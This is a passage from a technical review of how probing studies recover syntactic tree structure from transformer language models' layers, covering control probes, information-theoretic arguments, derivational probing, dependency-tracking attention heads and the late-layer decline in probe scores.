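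Control tasks could be adapted to separate distance from syntax. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on a model's step-by-step reasoning, where a step's position partly predicts its label. To control for this, it shuffled the true labels among steps at the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only what position predicts, so the real probe's lead over it measures what the real probe learned beyond position. The lead was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers. For syntax trees, the same control would shuffle the labels "linked" and "not linked" among word pairs that are equally far apart in the sentence.

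McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, compared word order and syntax more directly, as rival schemes for encoding a sentence. In a left-to-right model, the full stop is the earliest position whose vector can draw on the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues took these vectors from seven models, among them GPT-2-XL, Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-3-27b, and approximated them with the formula

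W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role. The product ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and W and b turn the sum into a vector of the right size. Under a positional scheme, the role of "cats" in the example sentence is "second from the left and sixth from the right". Under a syntactic scheme, it is the chain of relations from the word up to the root, which for "cats" is simply "subject of the root".

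They judged the approximations by feeding them to a decoder that had learned to reproduce each sentence from the model's real full-stop vector. On sentences with varied structure, the decoder did much better with positional roles than with syntactic ones. The full-stop vector thus seems to hold mainly an ordered list of words, from which a tree can be worked out, rather than the tree itself. The test somewhat favours order, since the decoder has to return every word in its place. It also provides little evidence about the vectors at the other words, which structural probes compare.

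The same paper has evidence for syntax in those other vectors. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b tasks such as turning an active sentence into a passive one, roles like "adjective modifying the object" approximated its vectors best. They could also edit the vectors so that the model treated an adjective as belonging to the subject instead. Edits based on sentence structure mostly worked, while those based only on word order mostly failed. So finding word order at the full stop doesn't rule out grammatical roles elsewhere, at least when the model has a grammatical task.

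### Amount of information and ease of reading

Even a probe that read nothing but syntax would not measure how much syntax a layer contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, define the amount as mutual information. For a grammatical property T and the vectors R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains once one knows the vectors. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence by a fixed rule. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no such rule can add information about T that its input lacked. The vectors therefore can't contain more information about the grammar than the sentence itself.

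The argument also works layer by layer. Let Rₙ stand for all the word vectors of a sentence at layer n. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the layer below, so

I(T; R₀) ≥ I(T; R₁) ≥ I(T; R₂) ≥ …

and the amount of information can never rise, although probe scores do, for half of the network or more. At layer 0, the vectors specify each word and its position in BERT, which is everything a parser needs. A score that goes up from there must measure how easily a probe can read the tree.

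A structural probe compares two vectors at a time, and attention moves information between positions. At layer 0, the vectors for "cats" and "chase" contain nothing about "in cities", so this pair can gain information when attention brings in the other words. But the gain needn't take many layers, because each vector depends on the whole sentence after a single attention step in BERT. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives exactly the same vector to words in two different sentences, which is reasonable for real numbers if one ignores rounding. If that holds from the first layer on, every vector already identifies its sentence, and later layers can't add information about it.

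The inequality alone would allow information about the tree to decrease towards the output. The same assumption rules this out, because a vector that identifies its sentence has lost no information about the tree. If the assumption holds, a rise or fall in the probe's score doesn't measure a gain or loss of information.

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question of whether a probe has "just learned the task". A probe can learn a task only if its input contains the necessary information, so in terms of information, learning the task is the same as finding the structure. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of I(T; R). In their experiments on naming dependency relations, BERT's vectors yielded more information than context-free word vectors in all eleven languages tested, but at most 12% more.

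This is a good argument against treating scores as amounts of information, but an unlimited probe should get the same result at every layer, which would make a layer profile pointless. How easily information can be extracted is worth measuring because the transformer's own components are limited too. Information that only an enormous network could extract from layer 8 is of no use to layer 9. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* therefore proposes that a probe meant to measure what a component could extract from a layer should have exactly the same form as that component.

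Only attention combines information from several words, so the paper's probe has the form of one attention head. It scores every pair of words as

aᵢⱼ = (Kxᵢ)ᵀ(Qxⱼ)

with two trained matrices, K and Q, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights of its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees. Because K and Q differ, a link from "cats" to "chase" can get a different weight from a link in the opposite direction.

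The English test sentences contain an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees, enough to pick one out of about 2.5 billion equally likely candidates. The attention-shaped probe recovered 28.0 bits from layer 7 of BERT, 27.7 from layer 7 of ALBERT and 25.5 from layer 9 of RoBERTa. When K and Q were forced to be equal, which makes the scores symmetric like a structural probe's distances, the best result was 23 bits. A single attention head could therefore recover some of the tree information that a structural probe misses.

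BERT's middle-layer peak appears with this probe too, so the rise and fall isn't an artefact of squared distances. The probe measures what a newly trained head could extract, not what BERT's own heads extract. When the researchers read trees directly off the existing attention weights, no single head came close to the probe. The heads could still capture the tree together, with each one covering a few kinds of link.

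### What a layer profile can support

When the probe, treebank and sentences are the same at every layer, a profile of scores supports the claim that a linear map or an attention head can recover more of the tree from the middle layers than from the last. This claim is about an average over links, most of which are short. Small differences between neighbouring layers are not reliable evidence. When Voita and Titov retrained an ordinary part-of-speech probe from a different random start, ELMo's two layers swapped places in accuracy, though their code lengths stayed clearly different. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe per layer, so a peak at layer 8 is better read as a peak near layer 8.

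The decline in probe scores calls for more caution than the rise, because none of the control experiments shows whether a transformer's upper layers would still score lower under the same controls. Hewitt and Liang tested their method on ELMo, as did Voita and Titov, and ELMo has only two layers above its word embeddings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell ran the nonsense-word test at whichever layers gave the best scores, and Diego-Simón and colleagues ran theirs at layer 16. If word identity becomes harder to read towards the output, as it did between ELMo's layers, a probe that relies on it will lose accuracy there even if the syntactic links are as easy to read as before.

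## How the tree is assembled from the lower to the middle layers

A structural probe's score rises from the first layers to the middle ones, but it is an average over all the links in a sentence, so we can't tell from it which links become readable first. In "The cats in cities chase the mice", two of the six links form the core of the clause by joining the verb to its subject "cats" and its object "mice". The other four connect words within the noun phrases.

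Someya and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, distinguish three orders in which these two groups of links could appear as one moves up the layers:

| Order | What a probe should recover first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | The phrases "The cats in cities" and "the mice" | The links from "chase" to "cats" and "mice" |
| Top-down | The links from "chase" to "cats" and "mice" | The links inside the two phrases |
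| Parallel | Some links of both kinds | The rest of both kinds, at about the same rate |

A spanning tree always connects all the words. If the model builds the tree from the bottom up, a probe on a low layer would therefore still connect the phrases to the verb, but in the wrong place, for instance by linking "cities" to "chase".

The first two orders resemble those of known parsing algorithms. A bottom-up parser attaches all of a word's dependents before it attaches the word to its own head, while a top-down parser starts from the head. These parsers take their steps one after another, whereas in BERT the steps are ordered by layer, and every layer processes the whole sentence at once.

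### Dating the links

Someya and colleagues trained their probes on 40,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, whose trees came from an automatic parser. The sentences followed four common patterns, including those of "The concert caused a major stir" and "The film received positive reviews from critics".

The probe for layer ℓ reads a weighted average of all the layers up to ℓ. If xᵢ(k) is the vector for word i at layer k, its input is

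mᵢ(ℓ) = γ Σ wₖ xᵢ(k)

with the sum running from k = 0 to ℓ. The weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1, and training sets them together with the scale γ and the probe's matrix B. If a new layer adds nothing useful, the probe can give it almost no weight, so the score should hardly ever fall. In BERT, it levels off around the middle layers and stays there. The method can therefore date the rise but is blind to the decline after the peak.

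To turn the scores into a date, let S(ℓ) be the share of the chosen links that the probe recovers with layers 0 to ℓ, and let L be the last layer. The expected layer is

E = Σ ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]

with the sum running from ℓ = 1 to L. Each layer number counts in proportion to the improvement at that layer. Suppose the share of correct verb links rises from 40% to 60% at layer 2 and from 60% to 80% at layer 6, and otherwise stays the same. The expected layer is then (2 × 20 + 6 × 20) / 40 = 4. Links that the probe already gets right at layer 0 don't count.

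Someya and colleagues computed this number separately for the links between the main verb and its direct dependents and for the links inside each phrase. In BERT-base and BERT-large, the verb links had the highest expected layer in all four sentence patterns, so BERT seems to assemble the tree bottom-up. In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, the expected layers were close together, which fits parallel assembly. But they designed the method for models that see the whole sentence, so it can't show how a left-to-right model extends the tree from one word to the next.

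Verb links are often longer than links inside a phrase. In "The concert caused a major stir", "stir" is three words from its verb, while no link inside a phrase spans more than two words. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers recover more of the long links, so BERT's bottom-up order may partly reflect short links being recovered before long ones. Comparing verb links and phrase links of equal length would test whether the type of link matters apart from its length. Length alone can't explain the order, though, because GPT-2 showed no such order on the same kinds of sentences.

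*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) looks for bottom-up computation without a trained probe. It measures how closely a network that combines words strictly along a tree can imitate a given transformer. On three tasks, transformers became more tree-like during training, and the more tree-like ones handled new combinations of familiar parts better. This supports the general idea of bottom-up computation but gives little evidence about which layers perform it.

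### Timing and agreement errors

If the order of assembly affects the model's grammatical judgments, its mistakes might coincide with unusual timing. Someya and colleagues tested this on 1,000 minimal pairs, pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one is grammatical. One pair was "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". They masked each word in turn and combined BERT's probabilities for the words into a score for the sentence. BERT-base gave the grammatical sentence the higher score in 984 pairs, and BERT-large did so in 983.

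The verb links appeared earlier than usual in the pairs that BERT-base got wrong, and later than usual in those that BERT-large got wrong. For example, BERT-large linked the subject and verb around layer 5 in one pair it got right, but only around layer 12 in one it got wrong. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best range of layers for assembling the clause, and that both models fail when they assemble it outside that range.

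This evidence is thin because it rests on 16 errors in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models show opposite patterns. The paper's example failures are also odd. "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" and "The senators behind the architects avoid spicy dishes" each contain two plural nouns, so a model that linked the verb to the wrong noun would still choose "avoid". Something else must have gone wrong, and the late or early links may be a symptom of it.

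### The pipeline claim and the trouble with average layers

The expected layer comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Older language software labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom, and finally decided which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on eight such labelling tasks and found that the expected layers in BERT broadly followed the same sequence. In their dependency task, the probe received two linked words and had to name the relation. They therefore compared syntax as a whole with other kinds of information, whereas Derivational Probing compares parts of one tree.

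Tenney and colleagues presented the pipeline as an average tendency, and some of their examples don't follow it. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to sports team only at layers where the probes had also identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, so a supposedly later stage seems to have corrected an earlier one.

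Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, reanalysed the results and judged the claim inconclusive at best. The expected layers correlate strongly with the pipeline order, at 0.93. But Tenney and colleagues had also measured which layers a probe weights most when it can use all of them, and the average layer on that measure correlates with the pipeline order at only 0.32, which could easily be chance with eight tasks. The largest single improvement also came within the first four layers on every task, and at layer 1 on six of the eight.

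The tasks can still have different expected layers because the measure works like a lever. An improvement of one point at layer 20 adds as much to the sum as an improvement of 20 points at layer 1. A task that is mostly solved at once but keeps improving slightly will therefore look "late". Three invented profiles show what the average can hide:

| Changes in a probe's score | Expected layer |
|---|---|
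| +30 points at layer 4 | 4 |
| +20 points at layer 1, +10 at layer 10 | 4 |
| +30 points at layer 4, −5 at layer 12 | 2.4 |

The second profile has the same average as the first, even though its score does not change at layer 4. In the third, the score rises at only one layer, but a late drop pulls the average below that layer. Reading a weighted average of layers makes such drops smaller, but Tenney and colleagues still saw some in the last one or two layers.

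Niu and colleagues also object to averaging layer numbers, because layers have an order but no fixed spacing. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may change the vectors far more than the step from 11 to 12. The objection is correct about the size of the difference between two expected layers, but not necessarily about their order. If phrase links had reached a larger share of their total improvement than verb links at every layer, they would come first under any spacing. The averages for BERT don't show whether this is true.

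Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, looked at the improvements directly. Their probes predicted the position of each word's head (its parent in the tree) and of its head's head (its grandparent). For "cities", these are "cats" and "chase". At each layer, they measured how much a probe gained from having that layer's vectors in addition to those of the layer before. They did this for BERT models in seven languages and worked out how much of the total gain came from the first three of the twelve layers:

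| Language of the model | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 79% | 81% |
| English | 79% | 57% |
| Finnish | 74% | 68% |
| German | 69% | 52% |
| Hebrew | 27% | 51% |
| Swedish | 78% | 67% |
| Turkish | 64% | 54% |

In five of the seven models, a larger share of the accuracy gain comes early for parents than for grandparents, as one would expect if BERT built larger structures out of smaller ones. The Hebrew model clearly shows the opposite pattern. In most of the models, over half of the gain on each task comes by layer 3, even though accuracy usually peaks between layers 5 and 9.

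Other results also make a strict sequence of stages unlikely. Niu and colleagues built a probe that selects which words and layers to use for each sentence. The selected layers hardly separated syntactic tasks from semantic ones, and they varied between sentences and between training runs. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found a rough pipeline in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the information for part-of-speech tagging alone was spread over many layers. Chen and Chin report the share of layers at which an effect holds instead of summarising it by one layer. For BERT, "phrases before clauses" is a reasonable description of the average, but the stages overlap a great deal.

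### Attention heads that follow dependencies

For the link between "mice" and "chase" to become readable from their vectors, information usually has to move from one word to the other, and only attention can move it. The attention step in each layer consists of several heads working side by side. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. Like the attention-shaped probe of *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, a head scores pairs of words and turns the scores into weights. Its output for word i is

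oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where αᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j, and vⱼ, the value vector of word j, comes from that word's vector through a trained linear map. If "mice" gives nearly all its weight to "chase", the head's output for "mice" is little more than the value vector of "chase". The layer then adds a transformed version of this output to the vector for "mice".

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested whether such heads exist. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's guess, with no further training. They checked the guesses against parsed newspaper text and compared them with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

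| Relation | Example of the direction of attention | Layer of the best head | Accuracy of the head | Accuracy of the best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "the" to "mice" | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "mice" to "chase" | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Object of a preposition | "in" to "cities" | 9 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject | "cats" to "chase" | 8 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | | 7 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

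Some attention heads closely track one syntactic relation, but no single head parses the whole sentence. Clark and colleagues trained a probe that combined all the attention heads, with weights that depended on the words involved, and it identified the correct syntactic head for 77% of words. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) also found attention heads in BERT and RoBERTa that tracked individual relations, but none that parsed whole sentences clearly better than a trivial baseline.

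The best head for determiners in the table is in layer 8, alongside the best heads for subjects and objects, so the order doesn't look bottom-up. Simpler heads in lower layers may explain this. Clark and colleagues found nine heads that put more than half their weight on the next or the previous word, and six of them are in the first four layers. Such a head would often connect "the" with "mice" just because they are neighbours. The specialised heads could then handle cases where a word's partner is farther away.

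The model may also have to copy positions more than once. In the exact layout that Coenen and colleagues described, each word is one step from its syntactic head. If "The" took its position from "cats" in a low layer, and "cats" then moved towards "chase" in a middle layer, "The" would no longer be the right distance from "cats" until another attention head updated it. A determiner attention head in layer 8 could make this update, but that is a guess that Clark and colleagues didn't test.

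The subject link is central to the clause, but its best head is the least accurate of the four specialists in the table. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of BERT research, also reports evidence that attention weights are poor indicators of subject-verb agreement. One reason may be that the information reaches the verb indirectly. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) removed the directions that separate singular from plural from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on later layers and on the choice of verb form. They concluded that number information travels from the subject to the verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) found a similar route from the subject's position at the embedding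 layer to the verb's position at the final layer. A head that connects "cats" directly to "chase" is therefore only part of the mechanism.

The feed-forward step also contributes. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units that respond most to syntax in several models. For agreement, these were mainly in the feed-forward steps, while dependencies that usually span longer distances, such as the one between a question word and its gap, relied more on attention. The study found few syntactic units in the middle layers, so the layers where a probe recovers the tree best need not contain the most specialised components.

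Individual heads can matter in newer left-to-right models too. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaced the outputs of single heads while models translated and measured how far the next word shifted towards a different sentence structure. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, the strongest heads had up to three to five times the average head's effect. In mGPT, an older multilingual model, the ratio stayed below two, so the effect seems to be spread over more heads.

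### Training a model without these heads

Heads that match dependencies could be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, tested this by training BERT-base from scratch with an extra term in its loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here L₀ is the usual loss for filling in masked words, the sum runs over all pairs of words that share a dependency link, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises attention along dependencies, and a negative λ rewards it.

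In ordinary training, the dependency-following heads appeared abruptly. Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy began to climb on BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs for English grammar. The prediction loss fell steeply throughout this period, which lasted 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. After 100,000 steps, averages over three runs were:

| Attention along dependencies | Prediction loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
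|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing these heads hurts both prediction and grammar, so the model does use them. Chen and colleagues call them necessary for handling complex grammar, but "necessary" is a strong word for a loss of seven points that leaves the model well above the 50% that guessing would score on BLiMP. They acknowledge that the suppressed model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what the heads provide.

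More syntactic attention isn't always better. Encouraging it left the BLiMP score unchanged and made word prediction much worse. Among ordinary training runs, models with more syntactic attention weren't reliably better at grammar. Briefly suppressing it at the start of training helped a little, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the suppressed models learned after about 6,000 steps. If suppression continued beyond that point, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never happened, even after suppression ended.

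The penalty may do more than remove syntax. A verb's subject and object are often the most informative words for guessing the verb, so some of the damage could come from losing direct access to those words. Chen and colleagues also read their trees from attention weights, so they may have missed any tree that the suppressed model built in its word vectors by indirect routes, like the one that Lasri and colleagues found for grammatical number.

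## How far readable syntax declines towards the output

Probes recover less of a sentence's tree from a transformer's last layer than from its middle layers. To measure how much less, let S(ℓ) be the probe's score at layer ℓ, p the layer with the highest score and L the last layer. The decline is

D = S(p) − S(L)

The same decline can be mild or severe. Joining each word to the next already finds about half of the links in English newspaper text, so a fall in UUAS from 80% to 50% would leave the probe little better than a rule that uses only word order. It therefore helps to divide the decline by the probe's best lead over a baseline score S₀:

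R = D / [S(p) − S₀]

R is 0 if the probe recovers the tree as well at the last layer as at the best one, and 1 if it does no better than the baseline at the last layer. Readable syntax disappears only if R is close to 1.

Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo show why the baseline matters. Their bilinear probe's accuracy on real links fell by only 5.2 points between ELMo's first layer and its second, which is the last. But ELMo's lead over an untrained recurrent layer shrank from 9.8 points to 4.6, so R, the share of the lead lost, is 53%. ELMo isn't a transformer, but a drop of a few points in a transformer could be just as large a share of its lead.

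D also tends to overstate the decline. The best of 32 layers is chosen for its high score, which is partly luck, whereas the last layer is fixed in advance, so D would be above zero even if syntax were equally readable at every layer. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the best layer on one set of sentences and measuring the decline on another. Otherwise, a decline of about a point is weak evidence that syntax becomes less readable.

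### What the layer curves show

Graichen and colleagues' review found that the middle layers most often give the best readout, which is good evidence that the pattern is common. But the review records only where the best layers are, not how far the last layer falls behind them. A model whose last layer trails its best by one point counts the same as one whose last layer trails by thirty. Graichen and colleagues caution that the middle layers are stronger on syntax but not the only ones to encode it, which is consistent with either a small or a large decline.

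The studies also overlap a great deal. BERT and its variants supply 58% of all results in the review's database, and studies of left-to-right models almost never use probing. Graichen and colleagues suspect this is a historical accident, since most work on left-to-right models dates from 2024 and 2025, when probing had become less common. The number of probing studies on masked models had already dropped from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

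Chen and Chin probed 13 left-to-right models using UUAS, the percentage of syntactic links between words that the probe recovers. In all 13, the score rises from the embeddings to a plateau in the middle of the network, then shows a "moderate decline near the output". They plot the last-layer scores but don't list them, so the exact size of the decline isn't available. The peak score is between 56% and 67%, depending on the model. Simply linking neighbouring words scores 49% on newspaper text. If it works as well on their web text, the probe's best lead over this baseline is only about 7 to 18 points, and a decline that looks moderate on the plot could be a large part of that lead.

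Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained structural probes on 32 models, 21 of them left-to-right. UUAS typically peaks in the middle layers, and for most of the models whose curves they show, the best layer is in the first half. That is somewhat earlier than in most of the models that Vigneaux and colleagues and Diego-Simón and colleagues tested, possibly because Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's initial embedding from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning. When the peak is in the first half, the score does not improve further over more than half of the network.

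T5 3B, an encoder-decoder model that reads a text with one stack of layers and writes its output with another, does not show the usual gentle rise and fall. Most of the layers that Agarwal and colleagues probed in it have a low UUAS, but layer 13 exceeds 70%. This is the closest either study comes to showing readable syntax disappear. Probes that failed to train properly at some layers could also produce this contrast, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other training settings.

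Separate evidence from ordinary left-to-right models indicates that syntax remains readable close to the output. Chen and Chin measured the distance between "what" and the embedded subject in questions such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she see him eat?". The two words are two links apart in both questions, but the probe places them farther apart in the first. This difference is statistically significant at 94% of layers in the median model. In five of the 13 models, it is significant at 97% or more, so at most one or two layers lack it. The probes for those five models must therefore still distinguish the two clause types at or very near the last layer. With 1,000 sets of questions, even a tiny difference can be significant, so this result is evidence against syntax disappearing but doesn't show how much of the tree is left.

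### Sentences with the same structure

The main exception to the decline comes from a different kind of measurement. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They ran the pairs through DeepSeek-V3, a left-to-right model with 671 billion parameters, and tested whether its representations of the first sentences were arranged in the same way as those of the second sentences at each layer.

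To do this, they found the nearest neighbour of every sentence in the first set. They then looked up how near the partners of those two sentences were in the second set, where rank 1 means nearest. They repeated the procedure in the other direction and combined the ranks:

similarity = 1 − (1/N²) (Σ r₂ + Σ r₁)

Here N is the number of pairs. For each sentence, r₂ is the rank in the second set of its nearest neighbour in the first, and r₁ is the rank in the first set of its nearest neighbour in the second. If the two arrangements have nothing in common, the average rank is about N/2, each sum is about N²/2, and the similarity is 0. If all the nearest neighbours match, every rank is 1 and the similarity is almost exactly 1.

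Syntactic similarity stays above 0.7 at every layer when the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens are joined end to end. Averaging the token vectors instead discards word-order information and lowers the similarity, but it still stays above 0.4. The similarity between sentences and their paraphrases, which reflects shared meaning, by contrast starts low, reaches a high level in the central layers and clearly drops only at the last layer. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b show qualitatively the same results.

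Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences that share a part-of-speech pattern. Since these sentences differ in meaning, the average, which they call a syntax centroid, should keep mainly what the pattern contributes. If X is a sentence's vector and S its centroid, then

X − [(X · S) / |S|²] S

is the sentence without its component in the direction of the centroid. Removing this component lowers the similarity between matched sentences considerably. It also cuts a linear classifier's best accuracy at naming the pattern from 85% to 10%, while removing the centroid of a randomly chosen pattern leaves 81%. The centroid therefore does carry the pattern. Its contribution to the sentence vector is more stable across layers than that of meaning, which is concentrated in the inner layers.

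This doesn't contradict the probe curves, because a part-of-speech pattern is not a tree. Acevedo and colleagues point out that two sentences can have identical parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last phrase modifies the verb, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", it modifies the noun "twist". They checked samples of their patterns by hand and found that each tends to have one structure, so different patterns do correspond to different trees. But a model can preserve the pattern without making any particular link readable. Most words' parts of speech can be identified with little or no context, which would explain why the similarity is already high in the first layers, where structural probes still do poorly.

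The averages in this study are over sentences. Averaging over layers, as in Derivational Probing, also removes the fall, but only because the probe for an upper layer still has access to the middle layers.

### Rhythms in single units

An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, looked for sentence structure in individual feed-forward units. They adapted a method from brain research in which people hear one syllable every quarter of a second while researchers look for brain activity that repeats at the rate of phrases or sentences. Their English text strings together four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, such as "hungry cats" and "chase mice". If each word counts as a quarter of a second, sentences recur once per second (1 Hz) and phrases twice (2 Hz).

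Let aₙ be a unit's activation at word n. The strength of a rhythm at frequency f is the size of

Σ aₙ e^(−2πifn/4)

with the sum running over all words. At 2 Hz, the factors alternate between 1 and −1, so the sum compares every other word with the words in between. A unit that is active only at the start of each phrase, with activations 1, 0, 1, 0, has a strong 2 Hz rhythm and none at 1 Hz. A unit that is active only at the start of each sentence, with activations 1, 0, 0, 0, has both.

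An and colleagues applied this to six models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A unit passed their initial test if its rhythm fell outside the range of 95% of the results from 1,000 random reorderings of its activations. The units that passed were spread almost evenly over all the layers. But about 5% of units would pass such a test by chance, and those would be spread evenly too, so this is weak evidence that syntax doesn't fade.

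A unit that responds to verbs will also follow the sentence rhythm if every sentence has its verb in the same position, even if the unit represents no sentence structure. An and colleagues therefore compared the text with a version that had the words shuffled within each sentence, and kept only units whose rhythm differed unusually strongly between the two. The even spread was found among the units before this selection, so it is weak evidence about how syntax changes with depth.

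### Tree shape without a trained probe

A structural probe learns which directions in the vectors to use. One can also take the distances between the raw vectors as they are and ask whether they could be distances in some tree, without saying which tree. The standard test is the four-point condition. For any four points a, b, c and d, compute three sums:

d(a, b) + d(c, d)

d(a, c) + d(b, d)

d(a, d) + d(b, c)

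Any four words in a tree can be split into two pairs in three ways. If you add the distances within the pairs for each split, the two largest sums are always equal. For example, in "The cats in cities chase the mice", "The" and "in" are three links apart and "the" and "mice" are one link apart, which makes 4. The other two ways of pairing these four words give 3 + 5 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8. Both of these pairings cross the path from "cats" through "chase" to "mice" twice, while the first doesn't cross it.

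The gap between the two largest sums measures how far four points are from fitting a tree. Half of this gap is usually written δ. Dividing δ by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points in the set, makes layers comparable even when their vectors differ in length. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2√2, so δ is 0.41, or 0.29 after dividing by the diagonal.

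*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to ten models from the Llama, Qwen and related families, using maths problems, programming tasks and two sets of ordinary-language questions as prompts. It samples 2,000 sets of four token vectors for each prompt and layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median value is 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers for all four kinds of prompt, and between 0.55 and 0.68 at the last layer. The value falls from the middle to the end for every combination of model and prompt type. By this measure, the middle layers are the least tree-like and the last layer is more tree-like, which is the reverse of the probe curve.

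However, these numbers can't come from the formula that Yang and colleagues give. Suppose d(a, b) + d(c, d) is the largest of the three sums. Going from a to b through c or d is never shorter than going directly, so twice d(a, b) is at most the total of the other two sums, and the same holds for twice d(c, d). The largest sum is therefore also at most that total, and so at most twice the second largest sum. This means the gap between the two largest sums is at most half the largest sum, and half the largest sum can't exceed the diameter. Half the gap, divided by the diameter, is thus at most 0.5 for any distances. For ordinary straight-line distances, which they say they used, the maximum is 0.29, reached when the four points form a square.

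The middle-layer values are more than three times this limit, and the last-layer values exceed it too, so the measurements must be of something other than the stated quantity. Until that quantity is identified, it is unclear whether a lower value means a more tree-like layer, which makes the reversal a doubtful finding.

### Linking each token to an earlier one

Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, also worked with raw vectors, but drew a tree for every layer instead of testing whether the distances fit one. They turned the distance between tokens i and j into a similarity,

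1 / (1 + ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)

and built the spanning tree with the greatest total similarity, on the condition that every link runs from an earlier token to a later one. Under this condition, each token simply links to the earlier token it most resembles. The choices don't affect one another, because every token after the first needs exactly one earlier partner and no set of such choices can form a loop.

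This rule can't produce the grammatical tree of the example sentence. "In" and the second "the" have no true link to any earlier word, but the rule gives each of them one. "Cities" has true links to both "cats" and "in", and "mice" has true links to both "chase" and "the", but the rule allows each only one. The resulting tree therefore has at most four of the six true links, however well the vectors encode syntax.

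Sakajo and colleagues weren't trying to recover grammar. They wanted to know how far the links in a layer connect stretches of neighbouring tokens. They counted all the groups of four tokens that the tree connects, and computed the share that occupy four consecutive positions. Applied to three different trees for the example sentence, the count looks like this:

| Tree over the seven words | Connected groups of four | Groups in consecutive positions | Share | True links |
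|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word joined to the next | 4 | 4 | 100% | 3 of 6 |
| Every word joined to the first | 20 | 1 | 5% | 1 of 6 |
| The grammatical tree | 6 | 2 | 33% | 6 of 6 |

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rises until about halfway up the network and then falls. Groups of three and five tokens show a similar pattern. Shuffling the input reduces the share, especially when it breaks the text into small pieces, so the pattern depends on natural word order. The pattern is also partly learned. In OLMo2 7B, the lower layers are much alike across training checkpoints, but the large groups in the middle layers appear only late in training.

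The curve has the same shape as the probe's, but a higher share doesn't mean better syntax. As the table shows, the rule that joins neighbours gets a higher share than the correct tree. Many phrases are short, so some of these local groups could well be phrases, but Sakajo and colleagues didn't compare them with linguistic units. They found that neighbouring tokens have the most similar vectors in the middle of the network. This could make short links easier for a structural probe to find there, but it can't explain the long links that deeper layers recover.

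### How the curves can differ

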